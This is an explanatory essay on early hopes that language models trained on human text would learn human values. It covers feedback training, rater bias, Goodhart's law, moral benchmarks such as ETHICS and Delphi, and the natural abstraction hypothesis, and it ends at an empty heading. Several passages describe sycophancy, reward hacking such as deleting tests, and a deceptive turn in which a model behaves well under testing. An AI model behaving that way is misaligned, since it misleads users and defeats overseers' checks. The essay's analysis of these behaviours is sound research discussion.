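# Early optimism that AI trained on human text would learn human values

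## What did people expect from machines trained on human text?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves intend or value. Between 2014 and 2020, a few scattered researchers gave reasons to think that alignment might be fairly easy. People have written a great deal about what they do and how they judge each other for it. A machine that learned to predict this writing might pick up the ideas people use to judge actions, and some correction from human teachers might then be enough to align it. Few of them held the whole view, and they disagreed about how likely alignment was to happen this way. The boldest version, called alignment by default, is the hypothesis that ordinary methods of building AI produce an aligned system without any special alignment research. All of these researchers wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

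### How the training works

Developers train today's language models in two broad stages. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data without labels. The developer cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, feeds the model a passage, and has it assign a probability to every token that might come next. If the model gave the actual next token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across a large part of everything people have put online. Nobody labels passages as kind or cruel, but a model can better predict the next line of a court judgment or a novel about a divorce if it has some grasp of what the people involved want. The optimists' hopes rest on models gaining that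 understanding as a side effect of learning to predict text.

A pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to help anyone. Feedback training then steers its behaviour using human judgments of its outputs, or a model of those judgments. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first tune the model on examples of good answers. Raters then pick the better of two answers, many times over, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by scoring each answer. Finally, developers train the main model to produce answers that score well. Developers now rely heavily on such later training. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability increasingly come from refinement after the initial training.

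Human raters can prefer a false answer to a true one. Suppose someone asks when the bridge in a small town opened. One answer correctly says the 1880s and admits to being unsure of the year, while the other gives an exact but false date in May 1891. The rater has a minute to spare and no access to the town archive, and the exact date looks more like knowledge. If raters choose it in seven comparisons out of ten, the reward model, under the usual formula, scores the false answer log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, above the true one. After many such comparisons, the main model shifts towards giving exact dates and away from admitting doubt. Hiring more raters of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of their preference but would not correct the mistake.

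Real raters do tend to favor confident answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a critique of feedback training, describes raters who often pick a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a 2024 finding by Hosking and colleagues that human preference scores overweight assertiveness relative to factual accuracy. Reward models have a similar bias. In an experiment in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached low confidence scores to the better answer in each pair and high ones to the worse answer, and a reward model then preferred the worse answers substantially more often.

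The rater's choice is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary targets in the 1970s, is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real thing once someone optimizes hard for it. If an answer's score is its true value plus an error, then picking the highest-scoring answer out of many favours answers with high value, but also answers with a large error in their favour. When value and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, on average half of the winner's advantage is error, though value still goes up. The problem is worse when a few of the available answers have very large errors, because a thorough search will find them.

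### The older worry

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had given the worry its best-known form years earlier, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It describes an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device cannot take instructions in English, so you give it a photograph of her and ask for the greatest possible distance between her and the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

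Each patch leaves other disasters open, because distance was only a stand-in for what you wanted. You wanted her alive, unhurt and not terrified, and you would rather the family dog survived too. Yudkowsky made the general point in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description that reproduces something exactly. He wrote that a description of every judgment a person would make is finite but not necessarily short, and that no wish is safe if it leaves part of that description out.

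In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that an almost complete description of human values need not give an almost perfect result. He imagined a mind with nearly all of human morality except boredom, which replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. Another mind has an accurate list of the feelings people enjoy but lacks the idea that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels the thrill of discovery forever without discovering anything. He thought more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one.

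Both essays assume a powerful optimiser. An assistant with no notion of boredom would make some tedious suggestions, and its owner would complain and get it fixed. The same omission would be ruinous in a system that could carry out its plan and that nobody could stop. Many of the optimists' disagreements with Yudkowsky depend on whether people would get the chance to correct such flaws.

In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), Kaj Sotala laid out a pessimistic argument he had earlier made himself, that catastrophe is likely because human values are very hard to specify formally and losing even a small part of them could be catastrophic. The argument assumes that someone has to specify those values, and perhaps nobody does. Sotala still believed that values were complex, but he found this less alarming now that learning algorithms were absorbing complicated concepts as a by-product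 of simple tasks. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered machine translation as a precedent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Engineers build systems that translate well without formally defining what translating a language means.

### Three claims that often travel together

The optimistic case needs three things to be true:

1. The model will know what people value.
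2. Developers can easily turn that knowledge into the model's goal.
3. Modest feedback is enough to do it.

Optimistic texts often assume that a machine that understands human values will also adopt them, or will need only a little feedback to do so. But a person can understand what someone values without caring about her welfare. A good confidence trickster knows that an elderly widow cares about her savings, her grandchildren and her reputation for good sense, because his living depends on knowing it, yet he does not make her welfare his goal. Feedback in the form of a bonus each time a client called him trustworthy would make him more convincing without reforming him.

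The bridge question has the same structure. A pretrained model may well contain a fair picture of both what the questioner would want if she knew all the facts, namely the truth or an honest admission of doubt, and what a hurried rater will click on. Human writing is full of evidence about both. The model might reply correctly if asked which answer a careful historian would prefer. But feedback training can still teach it to give whichever answer the rater will click on. Claim 1 would then hold, even though the feedback had installed the wrong goal.

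Claim 2 can fail before anyone collects any ratings. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes a hypothetical simulation of some human beings, molecule by molecule. The simulation would contain all the information about their values and could predict whatever they do. But nobody could use it as a guide to those values without first working out which patterns among the molecules are the values. Wentworth concluded that pointing to values is harder than learning them.

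Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in a May 2024 note added to his 2007 essay. Some readers had taken the essay as a prediction that machines would struggle to understand human values. He replied that it was about how much a superintelligence would have to *want*, and that he had never doubted its ability to predict what people want. A chatbot that gives sensible answers to moral questions is therefore good evidence for claim 1, but much weaker evidence for the other two.

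Good behaviour does not prove even claim 1. Sotala described an acquaintance with no emotional empathy who had believed, until a rather late age, that people cried as a tactic to win sympathy. This person was socially successful, even charismatic, so an examiner who looked only at conduct would not have noticed how badly they misunderstood what other people felt.

### Approval-seeking, and what it is not

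Approval-seeking means acting to be judged well, even when the judge would want something else if fully informed. The false date for the bridge is an example. A training process that favours whatever the judges like is enough to produce this behaviour, without malice or a plan.

Sycophancy is the form of approval-seeking in which a model tells people what they like to hear. For example, it might praise a weak business plan because the user is obviously proud of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces this to biased raters, who may endorse answers that match their own beliefs and so lead reward models to reward flattery. In the bridge answer, the model seeks approval but isn't sycophantic, since the person asking had no opinion about 1891 to flatter.

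Reward hacking means scoring well on the training or test measure without doing the intended task, as when a coding system asked to make a program pass its tests deletes the tests. It is broader than approval-seeking in one respect, because it does not require pleasing anyone. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described an extreme version while discussing DQN, a DeepMind program that had taught itself Atari games by trying to raise the score. A machine able to act in the physical world could open the console and change whatever produces the score, a trick known as wire-heading. When the measure is a rater's verdict, seeking approval can itself be reward hacking.

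Strategic deception requires much more of a system than flattery does. In what Sotala called the Deceptive Turn Thesis, a machine has values that differ from its makers'. It works out that they would change those values if they knew, so it behaves well under testing and waits until it is free to do otherwise. This requires a goal beyond approval, an understanding of its own situation, and a plan. A flattering chatbot may have none of these, so an old warning about scheming machines was not also a prediction of flattering ones.

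### What the authors had to go on

Most of the main optimistic texts predate OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, so they were written without evidence from either model. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, could write a passable page on almost any subject, though it often lost coherence. GPT-3, released in 2020, could take on many new tasks when given a few examples in its prompt.

- March 2014: Richard Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable would also notice when a plan contradicted its makers' intentions. As working examples of the flexible kind of mind he favoured, he could offer only human beings, about seven billion of them.
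- 2015: Russell, in the Quanta interview and in a short essay for the website Edge, proposed books, films and the web as material from which machines could learn human values. His showpiece of recent progress was the Atari program.
- Autumn 2015: Ben Goertzel, in an essay carried by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, argued that a machine with little computing power to spare would find it easier to acquire its teachers' values than to fake them. He drew on everyday observation, such as people who move to a foreign culture and end up sincerely adopting it. A follow-up that November, *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), applied the idea to a system that was still only partly built.
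- October 2015: Sotala answered Loosemore and Goertzel, conceding a good deal to both.
- January 2019: Drexler proposed training models to predict human approval from news, fiction, law and much else. GPT-2 appeared the following month.
- August 2019: Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave the interview that became AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). GPT-2 existed by then, but when he explained why machines might come to share human concepts he turned to image classifiers.
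- August 2020: Wentworth published *Alignment By Default*, the only text on this list to follow GPT-3. Its main example of a concept that networks learn is "tree".

"Optimist" is a loose label for this group. Russell thought the problem hard in practice, and Sotala still defended a weakened version of the pessimists' case. Wentworth gave alignment by default a roughly 10% chance of working in the short term. Shah guessed there was a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about the long-term future. The two estimates are compatible, because people might catch and repair a badly aligned system before it did anything irreversible.

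## Can a machine learn what people approve of by reading?

In an April 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, Russell said that a machine could get some approximation of the values people would like it to have, partly from books, films and the web. These hold a mass of material about what people do and how others regard it, from which a machine could learn "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why." Drexler later quoted Russell as saying that nearly everything ever written down concerns "people doing things, and other people having opinions about it".

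Russell's main technical proposal was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone's behaviour and works out what score that person seems to be raising. The Atari program, by contrast, was given its score. A household robot that sees its owner get up, make coffee and then look happy infers that the owner values coffee in the morning. The robot learns to play its part in a shared problem where the owner's values are what count. As Russell stressed in his Edge essay, it does not come to want coffee itself.

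However, a robot in a kitchen sees very little of life. It never watches its owner sit on a jury or forgive a brother who stole from him. People write about such things and usually judge them. Russell compared this to customary international law, which rests on what states habitually do out of a sense of obligation. A record of what states do would not be enough to show which practices they consider obligatory.

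### Five reasons, and some doubts

The Edge essay gives five reasons for optimism:

1. There is plenty of data about human actions and about people's attitudes to them.
2. To the extent that people share values, machines can share what they learn about them.
3. Companies have solid economic reasons to solve the problem as machines move into human surroundings.
4. Learning values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.
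5. A risk-averse machine that started with very broad assumptions about what people might want would talk to them at length, and explore their literature and history, before it did anything serious.

Only the first and fourth claims bear directly on whether reading is enough. The third is about markets. Russell illustrated it for Quanta with a robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven. One or two such incidents would ruin the product. But the market only gives companies a reason to fix mistakes that customers notice. Someone who asks when a bridge opened and gets a confident wrong date will probably never find out, and will keep paying for the service.

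The fifth reason is that predicting text does not by itself make a machine stop and ask before it acts when it is uncertain, so someone has to build in that caution.

Russell did not think any of this would be easy in practice. People are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", he wrote, and their values vary by region. He added that no one yet understood how much more harm a small error about values could do as machines became better at making decisions. In the interview he hoped to prove that a machine with the basics right cannot do much harm, even if it misses some minor parts of human values. Yudkowsky had argued nearly the opposite in *Value is Fragile*. Russell himself then asked whether systems would need ever better descriptions of human values as they became more intelligent, or would keep behaving well without them, and said he didn't know yet.

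### Approval as something to predict

Drexler turned Russell's remark into something closer to a design. In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed training models to predict human approval from existing records of how people respond to events. His suggested sources included news, tweets, history, science fiction, advice columns, sitcoms, court records, CCTV and works of moral philosophy, which together reflect millions of person-years of real and imagined life. He also suggested a public contest in which people would try to fool the system with difficult cases, so that it could train on its mistakes.

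Drexler wanted the model to predict P(*A* | *e*), people's approval *A* given an event *e*. An ordinary text predictor mostly estimates P(*e*), how likely *e* is to come next. In a detective novel, a murder in the library is very likely, but almost nobody approves of it. A system that confused the two quantities would treat whatever people often write about as what they want.

Drexler had two main uses in mind. The first was as a prior, a starting assumption that later evidence adjusts. Suppose a household system has wiped the counters and thrown away an old letter, and its owner says she likes what it has done with the kitchen. It is unclear whether she approves of both actions. The system could use a general model of approval to predict that people like clean counters and rarely like losing their letters, so it should not conclude that she wants her letters destroyed. Drexler thought such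 priors would help with what Christiano had called approval-directed agents, which choose the actions they expect their overseer to approve of.

The second use is as a constraint. Before a system acts, the model checks the expected results of the system's plan, including side effects that people would consider significant. Any approval model trained on human writing would reject the gas main explosion in Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump example. If the model could not confidently predict whether people would approve, but predicted that they would care, the system could ask someone. Drexler thought that even a poor model of approval should be fairly good at predicting what would concern people.

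The check covers only the consequences that the system predicts. If nobody foresees that a cheap new coating will poison a river, the approval model will judge a plan to make coatings and find nothing wrong. Drexler said this himself: the method may miss unpredictable, unintended consequences, but it can catch perverse plans whose results the planner intends. He also expected the difficulty to vary greatly by task. Criteria for approval might be fairly simple for a self-driving car, yet intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, where the classic problems of alignment return in somewhat milder form. And he warned that the same broad understanding of people, in the service of an autonomous corporation maximising profit without limits, could create enormous risks. (He treated advice optimised for its appeal to the client as a separate danger.)

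In 2023, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. His comment on this proposal began, "This has happened". He wrote that large language models provide models of human approval that people can improve and apply. He had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but the approval model is instead part of general-purpose text predictors. He also wrote that an AI system that "at least attempts to serve humans" can consult its model of approval and conclude that it should not maximise paperclips. This is reasonable for a system that already tries to serve people, but it does not explain how developers get such a system.

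### Learning from stories

By 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison at Georgia Tech had built a small version of the idea. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, they hypothesised that a machine able to read and understand stories could learn a culture's tacit values. Their example in the Georgia Tech announcement was a robot that has to collect a prescription as fast as possible, which it could do most quickly by robbing the pharmacy. An earlier system of Riedl's, Scheherazade, collected plots from people over the internet and combined them into a graph of the normal order of events, such as waiting in line and then paying. The new system, Quixote, turned the graph into a reward signal that gave a learning agent points for acting as the protagonist would.

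Quixote depended on asking people for ordinary stories about everyday errands. Published fiction would be riskier training material for a system that imitates protagonists, since many of them are thieves or murderers. A model of what people approve of has less of this problem, because it can learn from *Crime and Punishment* that readers, other characters and eventually Raskolnikov himself condemn what he did. Quixote showed that a machine can convert stories into rewards, but it was too small to show how much of human morality a machine could learn that way.

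### The first measurements

Between 2020 and 2021, three groups tested what language models had picked up. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral judgment. The researchers chose clear cases over dilemmas. Paid workers wrote most of the scenarios, other workers labelled them again, and the researchers threw out those on which people disagreed. Many examples come in near-identical pairs, so a model cannot tell them apart by reacting only to the words they share. In one pair, a woman gets too much change from a clerk and either knowingly leaves or instantly gives it back.

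For justice, duties and virtues, a model earned credit only if it classified every example in a related group correctly, so random guessing would succeed less than a tenth of the time. The researchers also made a harder test, filtered to reduce superficial clues. The average scores over all five areas, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Moral training | Ordinary test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
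| Random guessing | none | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3 | a few examples in the prompt | 39.3 | 32.3 |
| BERT-large | thousands of labelled examples | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | thousands of labelled examples | 68.0 | 44.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | thousands of labelled examples | 71.0 | 47.9 |

Hendrycks and colleagues began by noting that it was not obvious whether predicting text would teach a model anything about what people *should* do, but two comparisons suggest that it taught a fair amount. RoBERTa-large has the same basic architecture as BERT-large but was trained on roughly ten times as much text before its moral training, and it scored about twelve points higher on the ordinary test and sixteen on the harder one. On the harder questions about everyday morality, GPT-3 scored 66.0%, ahead of every model trained on the labelled examples (the best of them, RoBERTa-large, got 63.4%). The second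 comparison may overstate GPT-3's advantage, because the filtering used to select the harder questions can penalise models that resemble those used to do the filtering.

The models also learned very unevenly. For the well-being questions, the researchers trained each model to give every scenario a score *U*, using pairs in which people had said which scenario was more pleasant. If *s*₁ is the more pleasant of the two, the penalty is −log σ(*U*(*s*₁) − *U*(*s*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The same formula gave the false bridge date its advantage of 0.85 points. RoBERTa-large scored "I won $100,000" at 15.2 and "I won $101,101" at 11.5. By the formula, that gap amounts to about 98% confidence that a typical person would rather have the smaller sum. The model also gave the death of everyone on Earth a higher score than being in a severe car accident.

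Such a function predicts human preferences correctly for about four pairs out of five. If it were used as a goal, Goodhart's law would apply, since a hard search would favour scenarios with absurdly high scores. The models also had trouble recognising when people disagree. The best model separated clear cases from contentious ones with a score of 69%, where 50% is chance. This is a poor basis for Drexler's plan of asking a person whenever approval is in doubt.

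### A moral direction

A model's score on ETHICS reflects both what it learned from reading and what it learned from thousands of moral labels. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate what it learned from reading. They used BERT, a language model trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia, in a version that turns each sentence into a vector (a long list of numbers).

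They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed a vector for each question. Then they applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of points varies most. That direction, **m**, accounted for about a quarter of the variation. They scored a new phrase with vector **u** by computing **u** · **m**, which measures how far the phrase lies along **m**, and rescaled the results so that "killing people" scored −1.

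Nobody had trained the model to judge these phrases, but the scores correlated with people's yes-or-no answers at 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people recruited online, where 1 would be perfect agreement. "Killing time" scored 0.4, so the score didn't depend on the verb alone. On 966 pairs from the everyday-morality part of ETHICS, the direction identified the better action 84% of the time without any training on that dataset.

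Some of the errors are strange. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, close to "eating humans" at −0.7, although the people online strongly approved of eating meat and the students were evenly split. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1. A more serious problem is that the correlation with human judgments became moderate or disappeared when the researchers repeated the procedure with randomly chosen verbs. The direction emerged because they had started with verbs they already knew to be good, bad or neutral. So the information in the model was easy to read, but finding it required a little human moral knowledge.

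Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction as a constraint, much as Drexler had imagined. As GPT-2 wrote, a filter removed candidate words at each step that would have pushed the passage below a chosen moral score. The filter reduced the share of test prompts for which GPT-2 produced at least one highly toxic continuation from 9.8% to 1.2%. Nothing in the experiment optimised GPT-2 to get past the filter, though, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if a capable system were optimised against such a score.

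### Delphi

The most ambitious of these early systems was Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers assembled 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from paid online workers, into the Commonsense Norm Bank and trained an 11-billion-parameter model on it. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It classified mowing the lawn late at night as rude unless you live in the middle of nowhere. The public demonstration received more than four million queries.

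Delphi matched the workers' judgments 92.8% of the time on situations that were not in its training data. GPT-3, given no examples, matched them 60.2% of the time. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models trained on huge amounts of web text lack a moral sense and that developers need to teach them one explicitly. If that were right, it would be a problem for Russell's argument, because GPT-3 had been trained on more text than almost any system before it.

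Their results suggest a different explanation. GPT-3's score rose to 75.2% with three examples in the prompt and 82.8% with thirty. Thirty remarks about lawns and phone calls cannot teach morality from scratch, but they can show which kind of answer the questioner wants and how these workers distinguish "good" from "okay". The first test was also crude. The researchers attached a description of each possible label to the situation and took the combination to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability, a procedure that can fail for reasons unrelated to moral knowledge.

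A later article on the project, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), supports the same point. It reported that Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of its examples, or about 1,400 judgments. The other 1.4 million added about six percentage points. Delphi's starting model had already trained on questions about common sense, so reading alone doesn't explain the result. But most of Delphi's knowledge of right and wrong seems to predate its training on moral judgments.

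Jiang and colleagues also report that the newer models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the workers 79.4% and 79.5% of the time without examples, and they again take this as evidence that general training is not enough. However, some of the remaining gap must reflect the habits of one group of workers. Annotators in India scored 93.9% on the everyday-morality test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the missing 6% does not show that they lacked moral sense.

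### Where the tests stand now

Measurements like these have since multiplied and become less informative. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 conference paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. The number of such papers has been doubling about every 14 months. Of the papers surveyed, 96% rely on fixed sets of cases. Newer models may have been trained on the well-known ones, so a high score today could be partly memory. Three quarters of the papers compare the model's answers with a reference answer, even where reasonable people disagree.

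Nearly all of the tests also pick out the morally important fact for the model, as in "I cheated on my wife." An AI assistant in a hospital, reading forty pages of notes, would have to find for itself the one line suggesting that the patient never agreed to the operation. According to the survey, only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered. So there is good evidence that language models can predict ordinary moral verdicts about ordinary cases, but much less evidence about whether they recognize when a verdict is called for.

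Snoswell and colleagues add that the models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. They see this as an opportunity, because a model that judges well could help train one that acts well. The gap is also roughly what one would expect if reading gives a model knowledge of values but not the motive to act on them.

### Preferences and mistakes

Russell's first caveat, that people are irrational, raises a problem that more data does not solve. A man who buys cigarettes every Friday may want to smoke and be acting sensibly, may want to quit and keep failing, or may have no particular wish either way and buy them out of habit. All three explanations predict the same purchase, but he would need very different help in each case.

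Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the problem precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Call everything a person would do in every situation her policy, π. Suppose that it results from a reward function *R*, which describes what she wants, and a planner *p*, which describes how she turns wants into actions, mistakes included. Then *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees only π and has to recover *R*. But many pairs give the same policy:

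- She is perfectly rational, and her only desire is to do exactly what she does.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless of *R*.
- She is perfectly *anti*-rational: she wants the opposite of what the first account describes and always picks the worst way to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not help. Any pair that reproduces π must contain at least enough information to describe π. Each of the three accounts above contains that and only a few extra lines, so in terms of Kolmogorov complexity each is almost as simple as any explanation can be. The account we would call true, which separates a person's real wishes from her real biases, probably takes longer to write down. A learner that prefers simplicity would therefore tend to pick one of those three instead. To exclude them, it needs what Armstrong and Mindermann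 call normative assumptions, which it cannot get from observation alone.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had reached a similar conclusion less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version of the problem, the machine has unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in any circumstances. Christiano thought that even then, extracting a reasonable approximation of what the person wants was still an open problem. A perfect model of her behaviour also reproduces her errors. To find a better action than she would have taken, the machine has to distinguish her errors from the rest of her behaviour, and Christiano saw no good general way to do that.

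A machine that reads has better evidence than the coffee-watching robot for telling what people want from what they do by mistake, because people often write about which of their actions they regret. A man who buys cigarettes may tell a friend that he hates himself for it, and his wife may write to an advice column. Novels describe at length characters who discover that they wanted the wrong thing.

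Writing is behaviour too, so the theorem applies to it. An anti-rational smoker could be filling his diary with the reverse of what he feels. Learning from the diary requires assuming that people who say they regret something usually do. This is a modest assumption, and a text predictor does not have to derive it from first principles. It can pick it up from human readers, who take such statements at face value unless they have reason not to. The theorem shows that some assumption about people is needed, but it does not rule out a modest one that human writing can supply in practice.

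Drexler's proposal partly avoids the problem, because a machine can observe and predict whether people approve of an action without splitting anyone into a planner and a reward. But the prediction includes the approvers' own mistakes. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models share a human bias towards blaming driverless cars. A model should include that bias if it is meant to predict how people will judge a crash, but perhaps not if an insurer or a court is using it.

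People's writing can help a model account for mistakes that somebody has noticed. It contains many cases of people who approved of something, learned more and changed their minds, so a model can learn something about what a person would think if she were better informed. It is least useful for errors that everyone makes and nobody has written about, which are the ones a much more capable system would be most likely to encounter.

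### Whose approval?

All of this assumes that "people" is one group, but the people who produce most of the text and labels are not typical of humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Norm Bank's judgments come mainly from educated white Americans, and Jiang and colleagues list limited cultural awareness among Delphi's failures. BERT's moral direction may mainly reflect the values of English-speaking societies in this century.

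The clearest illustration comes from a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had received very little correction after its reading. Johnson et al. (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, studied its summaries of laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. The summaries presented Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty, a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminism as dating advice about the essential natures of men and women. These examples are interpretations of selected documents, so they do not show how often this happens. But they do show that the bias goes beyond ignorance of other people's values, because the model replaced the values in the text it was given with more familiar ones.

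Texts from the United Nations and UNESCO drifted less. Johnson et al. suggest that language written to win agreement among many countries resists this kind of drift. That fits Russell's second reason for optimism, which applied only to the values people share. The Indian annotators' 93.9% fits it too, although ETHICS had excluded divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment from its everyday-morality questions. Where values conflict, Russell suggested that machines might err on the side of doing nothing, but he admitted that this could be difficult. For example, a nurse's assistant must either tell a patient that she is dying or keep it from her, and families in different countries expect different choices.

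A more promising reply is that a model need not settle on one set of values. It could predict approval given both an event and a community, P(*A* | *e*, *c*), and a system that has read widely should know something about many communities. Drexler said any approval model for broad use would have to account for the diversity of human preferences, including how people feel about the preferences of others. Jiang and colleagues thought training on judgments from particular countries or languages would reveal what different moral communities share. Riedl went further and treated this dependence on community as part of the aim. He told Popular Science, for *How Can We Teach Morals To Robots?*, that a machine has to be enculturated into the values of a particular society.

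If a model could give different communities' views on request, the skew in its training text would mainly affect which view it gives by default. It might describe a Lagos grandmother's view of a marriage quite well when asked for it, and still give a Californian's view to anyone who did not ask. Models' ability to switch is mostly unmeasured. Only 13 of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether a model could adjust its moral outlook on request. Neither better measurements nor more training text would settle which community's approval a system should follow when its users belong to several.

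## Are human values a concept that any good predictor would form?

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis in Wentworth's *Alignment By Default*, many different kinds of learner will form roughly the same concepts, because some ways of summarising the world are far more useful than others. If human values are one of these concepts, a good predictor will form it without being taught to. A model without this concept could still predict people's moral verdicts from thousands of unrelated rules of thumb, but nobody could then find "what people value" inside it and make that its goal.

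### How a predictor gets the concept of a tree

Wentworth's simulation of people contains their values but doesn't show where they are. Similarly, a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest would contain its trees, but it wouldn't need the concept of a tree because it tracks every molecule.

A real learner has to discard most of the detail, and Wentworth proposed that it keeps whatever is relevant far away. Moving one molecule in a tree's trunk disturbs the air around it, but so do all the other molecules, and a few metres away their jostling drowns out the difference. The tree's height and species are more useful because they help to predict where there will be shade in the afternoon, what will cover the path in October and what other trees in the valley look like. A concept is a natural abstraction if it keeps all the information about a thing that is relevant far away, and if the exact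 definition of "far" hardly matters.

Wentworth's later telephone theorem, which he explained in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, supports this picture. If people whisper "yes" or "no" down a line, and each has a 1% chance of passing on the wrong word, the hundredth person has the original word with a probability of about 57%, and the five-hundredth with a probability of almost exactly 50%, which is no better than guessing. The theorem shows that, over long enough distances, the only information left is what each step passes on almost perfectly. An oak's genes, for example, are copied to other oaks with few errors, while the cracks in its bark aren't copied at all.

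In the same interview, Wentworth offered the way babies learn words as evidence. A rule for recognising apples has to give a yes or no for every possible image. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits, so a learner that considered every possible rule would need about that many labelled examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have a short list of things worth naming. Since other people's words fit that list so well, everyone's list must be similar.

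### A worked example

Suppose someone planted a wood with either oak or birch, with equal probability. One walker looks for acorns at the northern edge and another at the southern edge, a mile away. Each has a 90% chance of finding some in an oak wood and a 10% chance in a birch wood, since jays carry a few in. The table gives the chance that the southern walker finds acorns.

| What we know about the wood | Northern walker found acorns | Northern walker found none |
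|---|---|---|
| Only that it is a wood | 82% | 18% |
| It is oak | 90% | 90% |
| It is birch | 10% | 10% |

Once we know the species, news from the north tells us nothing more about the south. In general, a summary Λ has this property for distant variables *X*₁ to *X*ₙ if they are independent given Λ:

P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · … · P(*X*ₙ | Λ)

The summary "It is a wood" fails the test, because the two walkers' findings remain linked. "It is oak, and the lowest leaf on the third tree has a hole in it" passes, but includes a useless detail. The natural abstraction is the smallest summary that passes, which here is the species. Any learner, whatever its design, will predict one end of the wood from the other better if it works out the species.

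The condition does not guarantee that anyone can find the summary inside the learner. Wentworth told AXRP that a system could perform perfectly while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, so that everything in between looks like noise. He expected training to favour more orderly solutions, because they keep working when the data change a little. He had evidence for the concept "tree", which in several kinds of neural network corresponds to a single neuron or to one direction in the activity of a few neurons. He called this a simple embedding.

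### From trees to values

Wentworth gave "maybe a 70% chance" that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple embedding of human values. The obvious objection is that human values are a jumble of drives that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. He replied that trees are also a jumble of evolutionary accidents, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He thought it fairly obvious that "human" is one too. Because values are a property of humans rather than a separate object, he compared them to a tree's branching pattern, which is part of the information in the concept "tree". He was most unsure about how to treat such properties of natural abstractions.

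That doubt was well placed. The same man buys cigarettes every Friday and tells his friends he hates himself for it. To predict his effects on the tobacconist, his friends and his doctor, a model needs information about what he tends to do and say. It doesn't obviously need to identify which of these reflects what he really values, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that his behaviour alone would not be enough to determine this. But a model that represents him as wanting to quit and failing can predict that he will sign up if his employer offers a free course. People probably talk about wishes and lapses because it helps them make predictions like this. So there is some reason to expect a good predictor to form a concept of what a person wants, but the concept only has to be good enough for prediction.

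Values also vary more than trees do. A description of oaks in one valley applies to oaks in the next, but what one family thinks a daughter owes her parents may not match what the family next door thinks. Wentworth himself came to see differences between cultures as the main reason to doubt that human values are a natural abstraction.

### What the 70% was about

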